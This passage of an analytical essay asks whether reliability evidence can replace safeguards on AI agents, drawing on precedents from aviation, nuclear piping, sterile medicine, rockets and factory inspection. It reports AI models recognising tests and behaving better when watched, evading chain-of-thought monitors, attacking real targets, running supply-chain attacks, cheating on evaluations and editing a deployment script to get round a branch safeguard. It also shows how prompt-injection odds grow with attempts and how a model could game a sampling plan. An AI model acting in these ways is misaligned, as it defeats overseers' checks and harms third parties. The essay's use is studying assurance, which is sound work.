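The proposal keeps runtime monitoring because the world model may be wrong. The operator would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback if they diverged. A verifier that approves each plan before the AI acts is also a runtime safeguard. So even if the proposal worked perfectly, the AI would still run under safeguards, though stronger ones would replace weaker ones such as hurried human approval.

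Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They distinguish between avoiding faults, tolerating them when they occur and recovering from failures. Removing a safeguard means relying more on avoiding faults, which they consider infeasible for current AI because it requires a strong understanding of the system, its surroundings and its requirements. They accept the approach in principle and note that it is the main strategy for conventional safety-critical computers, which engineers can understand almost completely.

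In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier doesn't need to understand how the AI produces its output. The grid's verifier examines the plan, just as Necula and Lee's kernel examines code regardless of who wrote it. This is a good answer to the worry that AI models are opaque, but someone still has to understand the surroundings and the requirements. Engineers have spent decades modelling power lines, so a useful guarantee for a grid seems achievable. For a chatbot, someone would have to model how people respond to advice and define harm precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that good world models and specifications are hard to build, and hope that AI can help to write them. Until someone shows that this works for systems that deal with people, Bloomfield and Rushby's description seems fair.

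AI that writes software is a more promising case. A programming agent could write a packet filter and a proof of its memory safety, and the kernel could check the proof and run the filter at full speed. Nobody would need to certify the agent or know how often it makes mistakes, because a filter with a faulty proof would never run. The exemption would apply only to the filter, and the agent would keep all its safeguards.

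## Does a reliability certificate survive attacks, updates and changed behaviour under test?

Few AI systems can be proven reliable, so most certificates would rest on tests. A test result describes one version of a system handling one mix of requests. It stops applying when an attacker chooses the requests or the developer changes the system, and it may never have applied if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Safeguards have the same weaknesses. In 2026 the monitor that reads a model's reasoning, an important safeguard, became less reliable just as the model it monitored appeared to improve.

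### When an attacker chooses the request

Suppose a new version of the AI clerk wrongly approves only 1 request in a million. That is about one $200 mistake a year, so the company has no financial reason to spend $11,000 a year on a safeguard. Suppose also that every mistake involves one unusual kind of receipt, which the clerk always accepts but which normally appears in only one request in a million. A fraudster who discovers this can send that kind of receipt with every claim, and the clerk will wrongly approve them all, even though its error rate for everyone else is still one in a million.

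After 110 such claims in a year, even a safeguard that misses half of them would have paid for itself. After 1,000, the fraudster has taken $200,000. The clerk's overall failure rate is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the certified rate, even though the software hasn't changed.

An attack may work only some of the time. If an input makes the system fail with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

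1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 10%, an attacker who tries 30 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can search for the right receipt by altering a request slightly, seeing how the system responds and keeping whatever helps. If anyone can download the model, attackers can practise on their own copy. Random guessing, by contrast, would take about a million attempts, as many requests as the clerk handles in a year, and somebody would probably notice.

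Assessors can run the same kind of search before they issue a certificate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or, for the clerk, a receipt. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks on average, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and an 88% chance in 1,000. In a separate test with different attacks, the security company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the chance of a successful attack grows with the number of attempts, a certificate for a system under attack would have to state how many attempts it covers.

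A search that finds no way to attack a system is also weak evidence of its security if later attackers are more skilled. In 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

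Attackers' tools also improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. The network had no human defenders, one of its protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so a well-run company might have stopped them. Still, an assessor who had used Sol as the attacker would have approved a network that the next model could break into.

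### Is it still the same system?

An AI agent has more parts that can change than most software does. Its developer can replace the model, reword its standing instructions (the prompt) or connect it to a new tool, and its memory can change with every task.

Even a change to the prompt can affect how often a model causes harm. OpenAI tested how often its models did harm, such as making an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work full of deliberate traps. Adding a written policy to the prompt on when to ask the user first cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for one model, Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for another, Astra. An assessor therefore can't assume that a prompt's effect on one model will carry over to the next.

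An update can also make one kind of failure more common while reducing the total. OpenAI had both models continue, in simulation, 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If a company had dropped a safeguard against stolen credentials because of Sol's record, the upgrade to Astra would have weakened the case for that decision, even though the total fell by more than half.

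A new tool creates situations that nobody tested. If the clerk's developers let it send email, its earlier tests contain no case where it could have emailed a customer's records to a stranger. Memory is harder to control because it changes without a new software release. Suppose the clerk keeps notes on past cases and writes down that one shop's receipts are always genuine. That note will influence every later decision about the shop, but the version number on the certificate will stay the same.

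Researchers have paid little attention to whether evidence about an AI agent stays valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers relevant to validating AI agents and found that 105 concentrated on behaviour and only 14 on this question. The gap is large, although a single reviewer selected the papers and a count doesn't measure their quality.

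US medical device regulation has a procedure for planned updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices is final, as Mirto and colleagues note, while its broader guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime is still a non-binding draft.

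For the clerk, a similar plan might allow monthly retraining on new receipt designs, provided each version handles 30,000 test requests without a mistake. It would not allow a switch to another company's model or a refund limit above €500. A version right at the permitted failure rate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the developers submitted twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. To account for repeated testing, the plan would need a stricter test or a limit on how many versions the developers could submit.

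A change control plan covers only the changes that somebody decides to make. To catch other changes, developers of agents have begun to use a broader form of runtime assurance than the F-16's backup controller, one that checks throughout the agent's use whether it is still the agent that the assessors validated. Developers save copies of the agent's memory so that they can restore an earlier state, check new information before the agent stores it, and look for drift in its behaviour. The monitoring has to run independently, since an agent that has drifted may not report it. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents calls for this kind of assurance after deployment. Such assurance would help to keep a certificate current, but it is itself a safeguard, so an exemption that depended on it would replace one safeguard with another.

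### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by how often the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Some 2026 figures are much higher. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's test samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the figure was 50.6%. In the simulated Codex tasks, which look more like real work, OpenAI found them in 9.6% of Astra's continuations and 2.8% of Sol's. These counts are imprecise because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and may suspect a test during real work, as happened in 0.76% of the original Codex tasks.

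Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that developers grade, so a model that can recognise those situations might learn to behave well mainly in them. If a model never fails in tests it recognises, the assessor learns nothing from those tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the effect is then the same as if checkers overlooked half of the failures, and 30,000 requests without an observed failure support a certified failure rate of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

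Doubling the certified failure rate may not be nearly enough, because a model may recognise the very tests it would otherwise fail. Suppose that 1% of situations offer an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in plain view, and that the model misbehaves in 10% of these. Its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that it recognises 95% of the tests that offer such an opportunity and none of the others, and behaves well in those it recognises. It then recognises fewer than 1% of all tests, but its measured failure rate is 1 in 20,000.

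In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. By the rule of three, the second result would put the failure rate under those instructions below about 1 in 6,700. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra showed so much evaluation awareness that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

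OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement. When it excluded the Codex tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also asked an AI judge to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. These results are decent support for the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but weaker support for any particular failure rate, which a certificate needs.

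Detecting a test can also make a model look worse, since it may act carelessly when it treats the situation as unreal. The developer may then be denied a certificate the system deserved, but that is less dangerous than certifying an unsafe system and putting it into use.

A company can avoid artificial tests by collecting evidence from real use while the safeguard is running. But models sometimes reason about monitoring as well as about tests. If a model behaves well because it expects a monitor to catch misbehaviour, the company will see an excellent record and remove the monitor, and the model will then lose its reason to behave well.

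### Tests with the safeguards switched off

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models on hacking challenges with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI discovered the problem through an alert about unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

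The figure of 10 in 122 can't be treated as a failure rate, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort by one agent. Some tasks contained an error that made them seem impossible by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real, and has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

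AISI then built a simulation in which other AI models stood in for the internet, so no real system was at risk. On 28 September it reported that Astra had carried out "unsanctioned supply-chain attacks", which plant malicious code in software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

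Astra went out of bounds far less often when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI's system card reports that, in AISI's tests before Astra's release, this happened in 2 of 500 runs with those instructions and in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. Astra's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave towards real targets.

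OpenAI's own test gave the two models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra looked far safer than Sol in this test but far more dangerous in AISI's simulation, even though both organisations had switched off the cyber filters and used difficult hacking tasks. An assessor who had seen only OpenAI's result might have credited Astra with restraint it did not show in AISI's simulation.

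AISI's percentages bear on exemptions because an exemption would put a model into use without some of its safeguards, and in these tests the model did not always restrain itself. They don't estimate how often an AI clerk would misbehave because, as developers can fairly point out, the public doesn't receive models in the condition tested. OpenAI's standard filters are designed to block these attacks, and few customers set an agent a nearly impossible hacking task. In the simulated Codex work, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.06% of Astra's continuations.

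Other tests have harmed real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake connected their test environment to the internet. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake can still attack a real one by mistake.

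Less dramatic rule-breaking is common in such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by doing something prohibited or out of scope to reach the goal. Sol's rate was 12.6%.

### Do safeguards weaken first?

The same objections apply to safeguards. An attacker can search for inputs that fool a filter, and a new model can make a monitor's old miss rate obsolete even if the monitor hasn't changed.

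OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol by OpenAI's measures but harder to monitor. One of OpenAI's main ways of detecting misbehaviour is to have another model read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Astra has more control over this written reasoning than Sol had, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It can also do more without written reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. In one test, merely telling Astra about the monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result.

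The news site Forkast reports that when researchers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases it should have caught, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. This figure is second-hand and comes from an extreme test. OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and its working monitor checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Even so, OpenAI extended monitoring to all public use of Astra in which the model uses tools, while describing alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

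An upgrade that makes a model fail less often can still let more failures through if the monitor becomes worse at catching them. If an upgrade halves a system's failures from 100 to 50 per million but raises the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 20%, the failures that get through double from 5 to 10 per million. Removing the monitor would still be easier to justify under the break-even formula, because the monitor now stops 40 failures per million instead of 95.

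The drop in monitoring also casts some doubt on the evidence that the model improved. OpenAI judged the simulated Codex work partly by reading each model's reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 may come from worse detection. Worse detection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because many serious failures, such as deleting someone's data, are visible in the model's actions. But an operator who relies on a monitor to count failures can't use a lower count as evidence of reliability without checking that the monitor still works on the new model, for example by planting known failures and seeing how many it catches.

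Whether the certificate or the safeguard weakens first depends on the safeguard. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can lose much of its value after a single model release. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor that sees only actions would still flag many highly destructive ones, though it would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from an honest failure. A fixed limit, such as code that caps the clerk's refunds, doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so a new model need not weaken it unless the agent can change the limit. In one of the simulated Codex tasks, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and then tried to deploy them.

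## Which other fields let reliability evidence replace a safeguard?

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and spaceflight have let good evidence replace a safeguard, and factory inspectors have had a formula for doing so since 1943. Twin-engine airliners no longer have to stay within an hour of an airport, and some nuclear plants run without the steel frames that once restrained their main pipes. In each case the regulator gave up one protection against one hazard and kept the rest. The evidence usually concerned something engineers could measure within a few years, such as how often an engine shuts down. Rockets are the exception, because the rules allow reliability evidence to replace a safeguard but this option is rarely used.

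### Twin-engine airliners

For many years, a US rule generally kept two-engine airliners within an hour's flying time of a suitable airport, so that if one engine failed, the other would have to run for an hour at most. In *Airworthiness standards*, a notice about the Boeing 777, the US Federal Aviation Administration attributes the rule to concerns about engine and aircraft reliability. The rule forced two-engine airliners to take longer routes across oceans, while four-engine aircraft flew direct.

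Jet engines then became much more reliable. From 1985, a program called ETOPS let airlines fly certain twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport (FAA, 2003). The first approvals allowed 120 minutes, and from 1988 an aircraft could qualify for 180. The FAA kept the 60-minute rule and used a clause that already permitted deviations, so an airline without permission still had to obey the old limit.

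For an approval of up to 120 minutes, the FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the current design standards, requires the world fleet with the same combination of aircraft and engine to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours. Over the past year, that fleet must also have averaged no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, or one in 20,000 hours. A rate of 0.02 or less avoids a further condition, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US regulations. Defense Daily reported that the required rate for 180 minutes was 0.02 and that the twin-engine aircraft in service had reached about 0.01.

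The stricter limit more than makes up for the longer diversion time. At a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine stops during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000. At 0.02, the chance during a three-hour diversion is 1 in 17,000. On an eight-hour flight at the 0.02 rate, the chance that one engine stops and the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 50 million if the failures are independent.

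Nobody could have confirmed that last figure by waiting for double failures. But 250,000 engine-hours at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours should include about five single shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate, so the FAA could base its decision on single shutdowns instead.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent, as it was for the AI clerk and its safeguard. In August 2001, an Air Transat A330 crossing the Atlantic developed a fuel leak. The crew fed fuel from the good side to the leaking side, and both engines ran out of fuel and stopped, as even perfect engines would have. The pilots glided the aircraft to a runway in the Azores, and everyone survived.

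Hazards like this explain much of what ETOPS kept in place. An airline must still have an airport within the new limit, and its approval depends on design features and maintenance procedures as well as on the shutdown rate. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned the program into a full regulation, cited the risks of running out of fuel, fires in the cargo hold and loss of cabin pressure. Any of these is dangerous three hours from land, however many engines the aircraft has. The program had begun by relaxing a rule for twins, but the regulation therefore added duties for aircraft with more than two engines. It exempted their all-cargo flights from most of its requirements, according to the FAA's *Draft Advisory Circular 120-42B, Extended Operations (ETOPS) and Polar Operations* (2007).

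The manufacturers must keep reporting the shutdown rate. If it rises above the approved level, the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile requires them to tell airlines what to fix. The FAA can also withdraw an airline's authorization, which would limit its twin-engine planes to shorter routes the next day.

The FAA may accept fewer than the 250,000 hours if an applicant offers other evidence. The Boeing 777 already had 180-minute approval when it entered service in 1995, based on extra design analysis and testing. An AI developer would most like to copy this part of ETOPS, but Boeing's engineers could draw on decades of experience with how jet engines fail, and they tested for causes they already knew.

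### Nuclear piping

The main pipes of a pressurized-water reactor carry water at more than 300°C and about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If one snapped, the escaping water would make the broken ends thrash like a loose garden hose and might wreck nearby equipment. General Design Criterion 4, a US rule, required designers to protect against this, so they fitted pipe-whip restraints, which are heavy steel frames around the pipes, and shields to deflect the jets of water.

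The restraints had drawbacks. *Protection Against Postulated Piping Failures in Fluid Systems Outside Containment*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how restraints and similar supports made piping in newer plants much more rigid. Pipes need room to expand as they heat up, so added rigidity can increase the stress on them. The restraint frames also got in the way of inspectors looking for cracks, and working around them exposed the inspectors to more radiation.

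Engineers proposed an alternative called leak-before-break. Tough steel tears slowly, so a crack should go through the pipe wall and leak long before it is big enough to break the pipe. Operators would notice the leak and shut down the reactor. To use this argument, a plant's engineers work out the smallest leak the plant can reliably detect, typically about 4 litres a minute. They calculate the size of a crack that would leak ten times as fast, and show that a crack would have to be at least twice that long to break the pipe. Pipes prone to corrosion, fatigue or sudden pressure surges don't qualify, because cracks in them might not grow the way the calculation assumes.

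The NRC accepted the argument in stages. In April 1986 it changed the criterion for the main pipes of pressurized-water reactors only, and in 1987 its staff reviewed its plan to extend the change to other piping. Under the amended criterion, a plant may ignore the thrashing and the jets if analyses approved by the NRC show that the chance of a rupture is extremely low. In a related letter, *Relaxation in Arbitrary Intermediate Pipe Rupture Requirements* (1987), the NRC stopped requiring protection against the effects of breaks that designers had to assume at intermediate points along a pipe. This let plants remove the restraints and shields that served no other purpose.

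The NRC treated a complete break of the largest pipe as too unlikely to require restraints, but still required emergency cooling and the containment building to cope with one. These decisions are consistent if the leak-before-break analysis might be wrong. Removing the restraints saved money and made inspection easier, but without the containment, the public would have had no protection from such a break if the analysis was wrong.

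Leak-before-break analyses turned out to be partly mistaken, because they had treated reactors' main pipes as free from a kind of corrosion that was later found in one of them. In October 2000, workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, which had shut down to refuel, found a large deposit of boric acid near one of the reactor's main pipes. Boric acid is dissolved in the cooling water, so a deposit indicates a leak. The water had come through a crack in the weld that joined the pipe to the reactor vessel, which was made of a nickel alloy that slowly cracks under stress in hot reactor water.

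The incident supports the physical argument for leak-before-break more than the original analysis, which had left out the cause of the crack. Supporters could call it a success because the pipe leaked and did not break. But the crack ran along the pipe, which is less dangerous than running around it. The leak was too small to force a shutdown under the plant's limits, and workers found it by the residue it left. If the crack had run around the pipe, operators would have had to rely on it leaking faster before it grew too long.

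The plant's owner cut out the weld and installed a new section of pipe, using an alloy that resists this cracking better. The NRC warned other plants and, over the next decade, tightened its requirements for welds of the older alloy. In 2011 it made a program of regular inspections mandatory, but it issued no general order to put restraints back. The NRC can withdraw an approval if the analysis behind it no longer holds. However, rebuilding steel frames around radioactive pipes is slow and hazardous, so when the evidence weakened, adding inspections was much easier than restoring the safeguard.

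### Sterile medicines

A maker of injectable medicine traditionally checks a finished batch by taking a sample, often 20 containers, and incubating the contents for two weeks to see whether anything grows. The test sounds like a sensible last check, but it is very weak. If 1% of the containers are contaminated, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The batch would pass more than four times in five. A batch would have a 95% chance of failing only if about 14% of its containers were contaminated. The usual target for medicine sterilized in its final container is no more than one contaminated container in a million, and a batch with a hundred times that rate would fail only once in 500 tests. Testing more containers wouldn't solve the problem, because the test destroys each one. A laboratory can also contaminate a sample by accident, so when batches are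 this clean, most positive results are probably false alarms.

The US Pharmacopeia sets standards for medicines. Its *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products* calls the final sterility test "statistically ill-suited" to such products and prefers records of the sterilization itself, such as the heat or radiation the batch received. Releasing batches on these records, without the test, is called parametric release.

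The records are informative because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. If each container starts with N₀ microbes, and it takes D minutes at the sterilizing temperature to kill 90% of them, the expected number left after t minutes is:

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

If each container starts with 100 microbes and D is one minute, eight minutes of heat leave an average of one survivor per million containers. Thermometers and clocks can confirm that the batch was heated for eight minutes, which is far easier than finding the one bad container.

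But the formula also depends on how many microbes are present at the start. If a dirty ingredient raises that number from 100 to 10,000, the same eight minutes leave one survivor in 10,000 containers, and the thermometer readings are still normal. Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* therefore still requires a manufacturer with permission for parametric release to count the microbes in samples of every batch before sterilizing it, and to take those samples where contamination is likely to be worst.

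The PIC/S *Guidance on Parametric Release*, from an international group of medicine inspectorates, lets process data replace the final sterility test only for products sterilized in their final, sealed container. Some medicines can't survive that, so manufacturers sterilize the ingredients and fill the containers in a very clean room. A worker's torn glove could then contaminate a single vial, and temperature records wouldn't reveal it. These products therefore keep the final sterility test. It is a poor test and no more sensitive for them, but it is more useful because the process data can't show whether an individual container is sterile.

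The officials who assess the product and those who inspect the factory jointly grant permission to skip the sterility test, and they can jointly withdraw it. If a batch fails to meet the approved process limits, the manufacturer can't use a clean sterility test to justify releasing it. Without this rule, a company could ignore a broken sterilizer and rely on a test that misses most contaminated batches.

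Regulators have since extended the approach. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) notes that the earlier EU guideline covered only the sterility test. The revision adds real-time release testing, in which manufacturers judge other qualities of a medicine from measurements taken during production instead of testing for them at the end.

### Rocket launches

If a rocket goes off course, its flight safety system can destroy it or cut its engines before it reaches a populated area. Older US rules required a highly reliable system of this kind on every guided expendable rocket, according to *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort*, which describes the proposal to replace those rules. The replacement, Part 450, has been in force since 2021 and lets some rockets fly without a flight safety system.

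The current text, reproduced in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, gives a rocket operator three ways to protect the public from a disaster during each phase of flight. The operator can use flight abort, show that a rocket failure would be unlikely to hurt anyone, or establish that the rocket has "sufficient demonstrated reliability" for that phase.

The second option depends only on how much harm a failure would do. For each foreseeable type of failure, the operator must show that the expected number of people seriously hurt, if the failure happens, is no more than 0.001. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a guide to these rules, recommends simulating at least 300 versions of each failure for every second of flight. The calculation leaves out the chance that the rocket fails in the first place, so reliability doesn't help a rocket qualify, and an unreliable one might qualify if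 it flew over an empty ocean. The engineers must also do the calculation as if the rocket had no flight abort, so the operator can't get credit for the safeguard it wants to remove.

For the third option, the FAA uses ordinary aircraft as its benchmark. Small private and business aircraft have about 8 fatal accidents per million flights, and each kills an average of 0.01 people on the ground. Airliners have about 0.8 fatal accidents per million flights, and each kills an average of about one person on the ground. The FAA draws a straight line between these two points on a logarithmic graph to find the tolerable failure rate for a rocket. For example, a rocket whose failure would be expected to hurt 0.1 people should fail no more than about 2.5 times per million flights.

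No rocket has flown nearly enough to demonstrate even the looser end of that scale. The FAA calculates that a vehicle would need 87,000 flights without a failure to show a failure rate of 8 per million with just 50% confidence. For 95% confidence, it would need about 375,000 by the rule of three. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. At that pace, the whole industry would need almost nine years to make 87,000 flights, even if it used a single type of rocket.

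The FAA expects only one kind of flight phase to qualify on reliability grounds at first, the one in which an aircraft carries the rocket up to its launch point. The aircraft would need an airworthiness certificate and a long flight history. The FAA thinks rockets may build up the necessary history in time. It would not treat a vehicle with small modifications as a new one.

An operator can also switch off flight abort partway through a flight. It must first confirm that the rocket is working properly and can complete a useful mission. After that, it no longer has to abort to prevent a disaster if no critical events remain, such as the ignition of a main engine, and aborting would not materially reduce the risk. Aborting can be dangerous because it scatters debris. The rules therefore require operators to set their limits so that an abort doesn't put the public at more risk than letting the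 rocket continue.

At present these conditions must hold for the rest of the flight. In November 2026 the FAA proposed applying them one phase at a time, so an operator could turn the abort system off and later back on, as Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports. The agency also proposed a new option for spacecraft that fall back to Earth uncontrolled. Their operators could avoid the casualty calculation by showing that the craft would break into pieces too small and scattered to hurt several people at once. The FAA says none of these craft comes close to the reliability required under the third option. Both proposals would ease the rules based on the harm a failure would cause or an abort could prevent, and neither would lower the standard for demonstrated reliability.

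Whichever option an operator chooses, the launch must still meet the limits on public risk. Expected public casualties can't exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch, and no member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of being hurt. After each flight, the operator must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any discrepancy before the vehicle flies again. The FAA can suspend or revoke the licence if it isn't satisfied.

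### Factory inspection

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. It allows a factory to inspect less when quality is good and makes it inspect everything again when quality slips. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the procedure:

1. Check every item until i items in a row have passed.
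2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen as they come.
3. If a checked item is defective, return to step 1.

Suppose that i is 250, f is 10%, and 1% of items are defective. The probability that 250 items in a row are good is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the inspectors will usually have to restart their count several times. On average, they check about 1,130 items before they can begin sampling. They then check about 100 of the next 1,000 items, on average, before they find a defect and return to full inspection.

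Over the whole cycle they check about 1,230 of every 2,130 items, or 58%. The general formula for this share, with p as the defect rate, is:

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

If the inspectors replace every defective item they find, the share of defective items leaving the factory is p × (1 − F). In this example that is about 0.42%. The table gives the results for other defect rates.

| Defective items made | Items checked | Defective items leaving |
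|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.11% |

The last column rises and then falls because a production line with a very high defect rate rarely gets out of full inspection. With these settings, the share of defective items leaving the factory is at most about 0.44%, whatever the line's defect rate. A manager can therefore promise customers a limit without knowing that rate. The first defect found during sampling ends the exemption, so no official has to decide when to withdraw it.

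The guarantee assumes a stable process, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* describes as one where every item has the same chance of being defective and one defect doesn't make another more likely. Real machines drift and break, so they may not meet this assumption. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a different limit without it.

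The limit can be much worse if a supplier knows when the inspectors are sampling. The supplier can send 250 good items to earn the lighter checks, and then send only defective ones. If each item now has a 10% chance of inspection, an average of nine defective items get through before the inspectors catch one. The supplier then sends another 250 good items and repeats the cycle. About 9 in every 260 items leave the factory defective, or 3.5%, which is eight times the limit for a stable process. An AI model that behaved well only while closely checked could exploit the plan in the same way.

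Dodge's settings would also need to change for the AI clerk. At 1 wrong approval in 10,000, the clerk would pass 250 checks in a row nearly every time, so the reviewers would check only about 10% of its decisions and stop about 10% of its mistakes. If i were raised to 30,000, they would check about 69% of decisions. They would soon check only about 10% of decisions by a better clerk that erred once in a million, but would practically always check every decision by a worse one that erred once in 1,000. This way of running an exemption is appealing because it needs no prior belief about how good the clerk is. Utah's falling rate of human review for AI prescription renewals follows a similar idea. But if forged receipts fooled the reviewer, the clerk's approvals of them would still count as correct towards the 30,000.

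### What the accepted exchanges have in common

Some regulators refuse to let reliability evidence replace a safeguard, however good the record. Where regulators have allowed it, they could usually monitor something that was more common than the disaster or came before it. Shutdowns of one engine are far more frequent than shutdowns of both, a pipe should leak before it breaks, and temperature records show whether a sterilizer worked. The FAA has no accepted substitute measure for most of a rocket's flight, so it must count whole failures and asks for 87,000 flights. A company can count the clerk's ordinary mistakes, but nobody has established which small errors by an AI agent reliably come before a catastrophic one.

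The permission also applied to something specific that stayed largely the same, such as one combination of aircraft and engine or one product in one type of container. Engineers knew the main ways it could fail. When they missed one, as at V.C. Summer, emergency cooling and containment were still in place. In parametric release, by contrast, nothing after the sterilizer protects the patient, so regulators require a microbe count on every batch.

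In the best cases, the warning of a failure didn't depend on the safeguard that was removed. Pilots notice when an engine stops, whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three. To get a similar warning, a refund company that removed its safeguard would have to keep checking a random sample, as Dodge's inspectors do.

Some of the safeguards were easier to give up because they were poor. The sterility test missed a 1% contamination rate four times in five, and the pipe restraints made inspection harder. Regulators could drop these without believing that the system was close to perfect, because the replacement evidence or the other protections did more for safety. The same argument would justify replacing hurried human approval of an AI agent's actions with a better monitor, but not removing a filter that works.

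None of these approvals had to withstand an opponent who studied the evidence and looked for a way around it. Engines don't run better during the 250,000 hours that count towards an approval, and bacteria don't respond to inspection either. A long clean record is much weaker evidence of reliability when whatever is being inspected can respond, as Dodge's imaginary supplier does.

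## Where do safety regulators refuse, however reliable the system?

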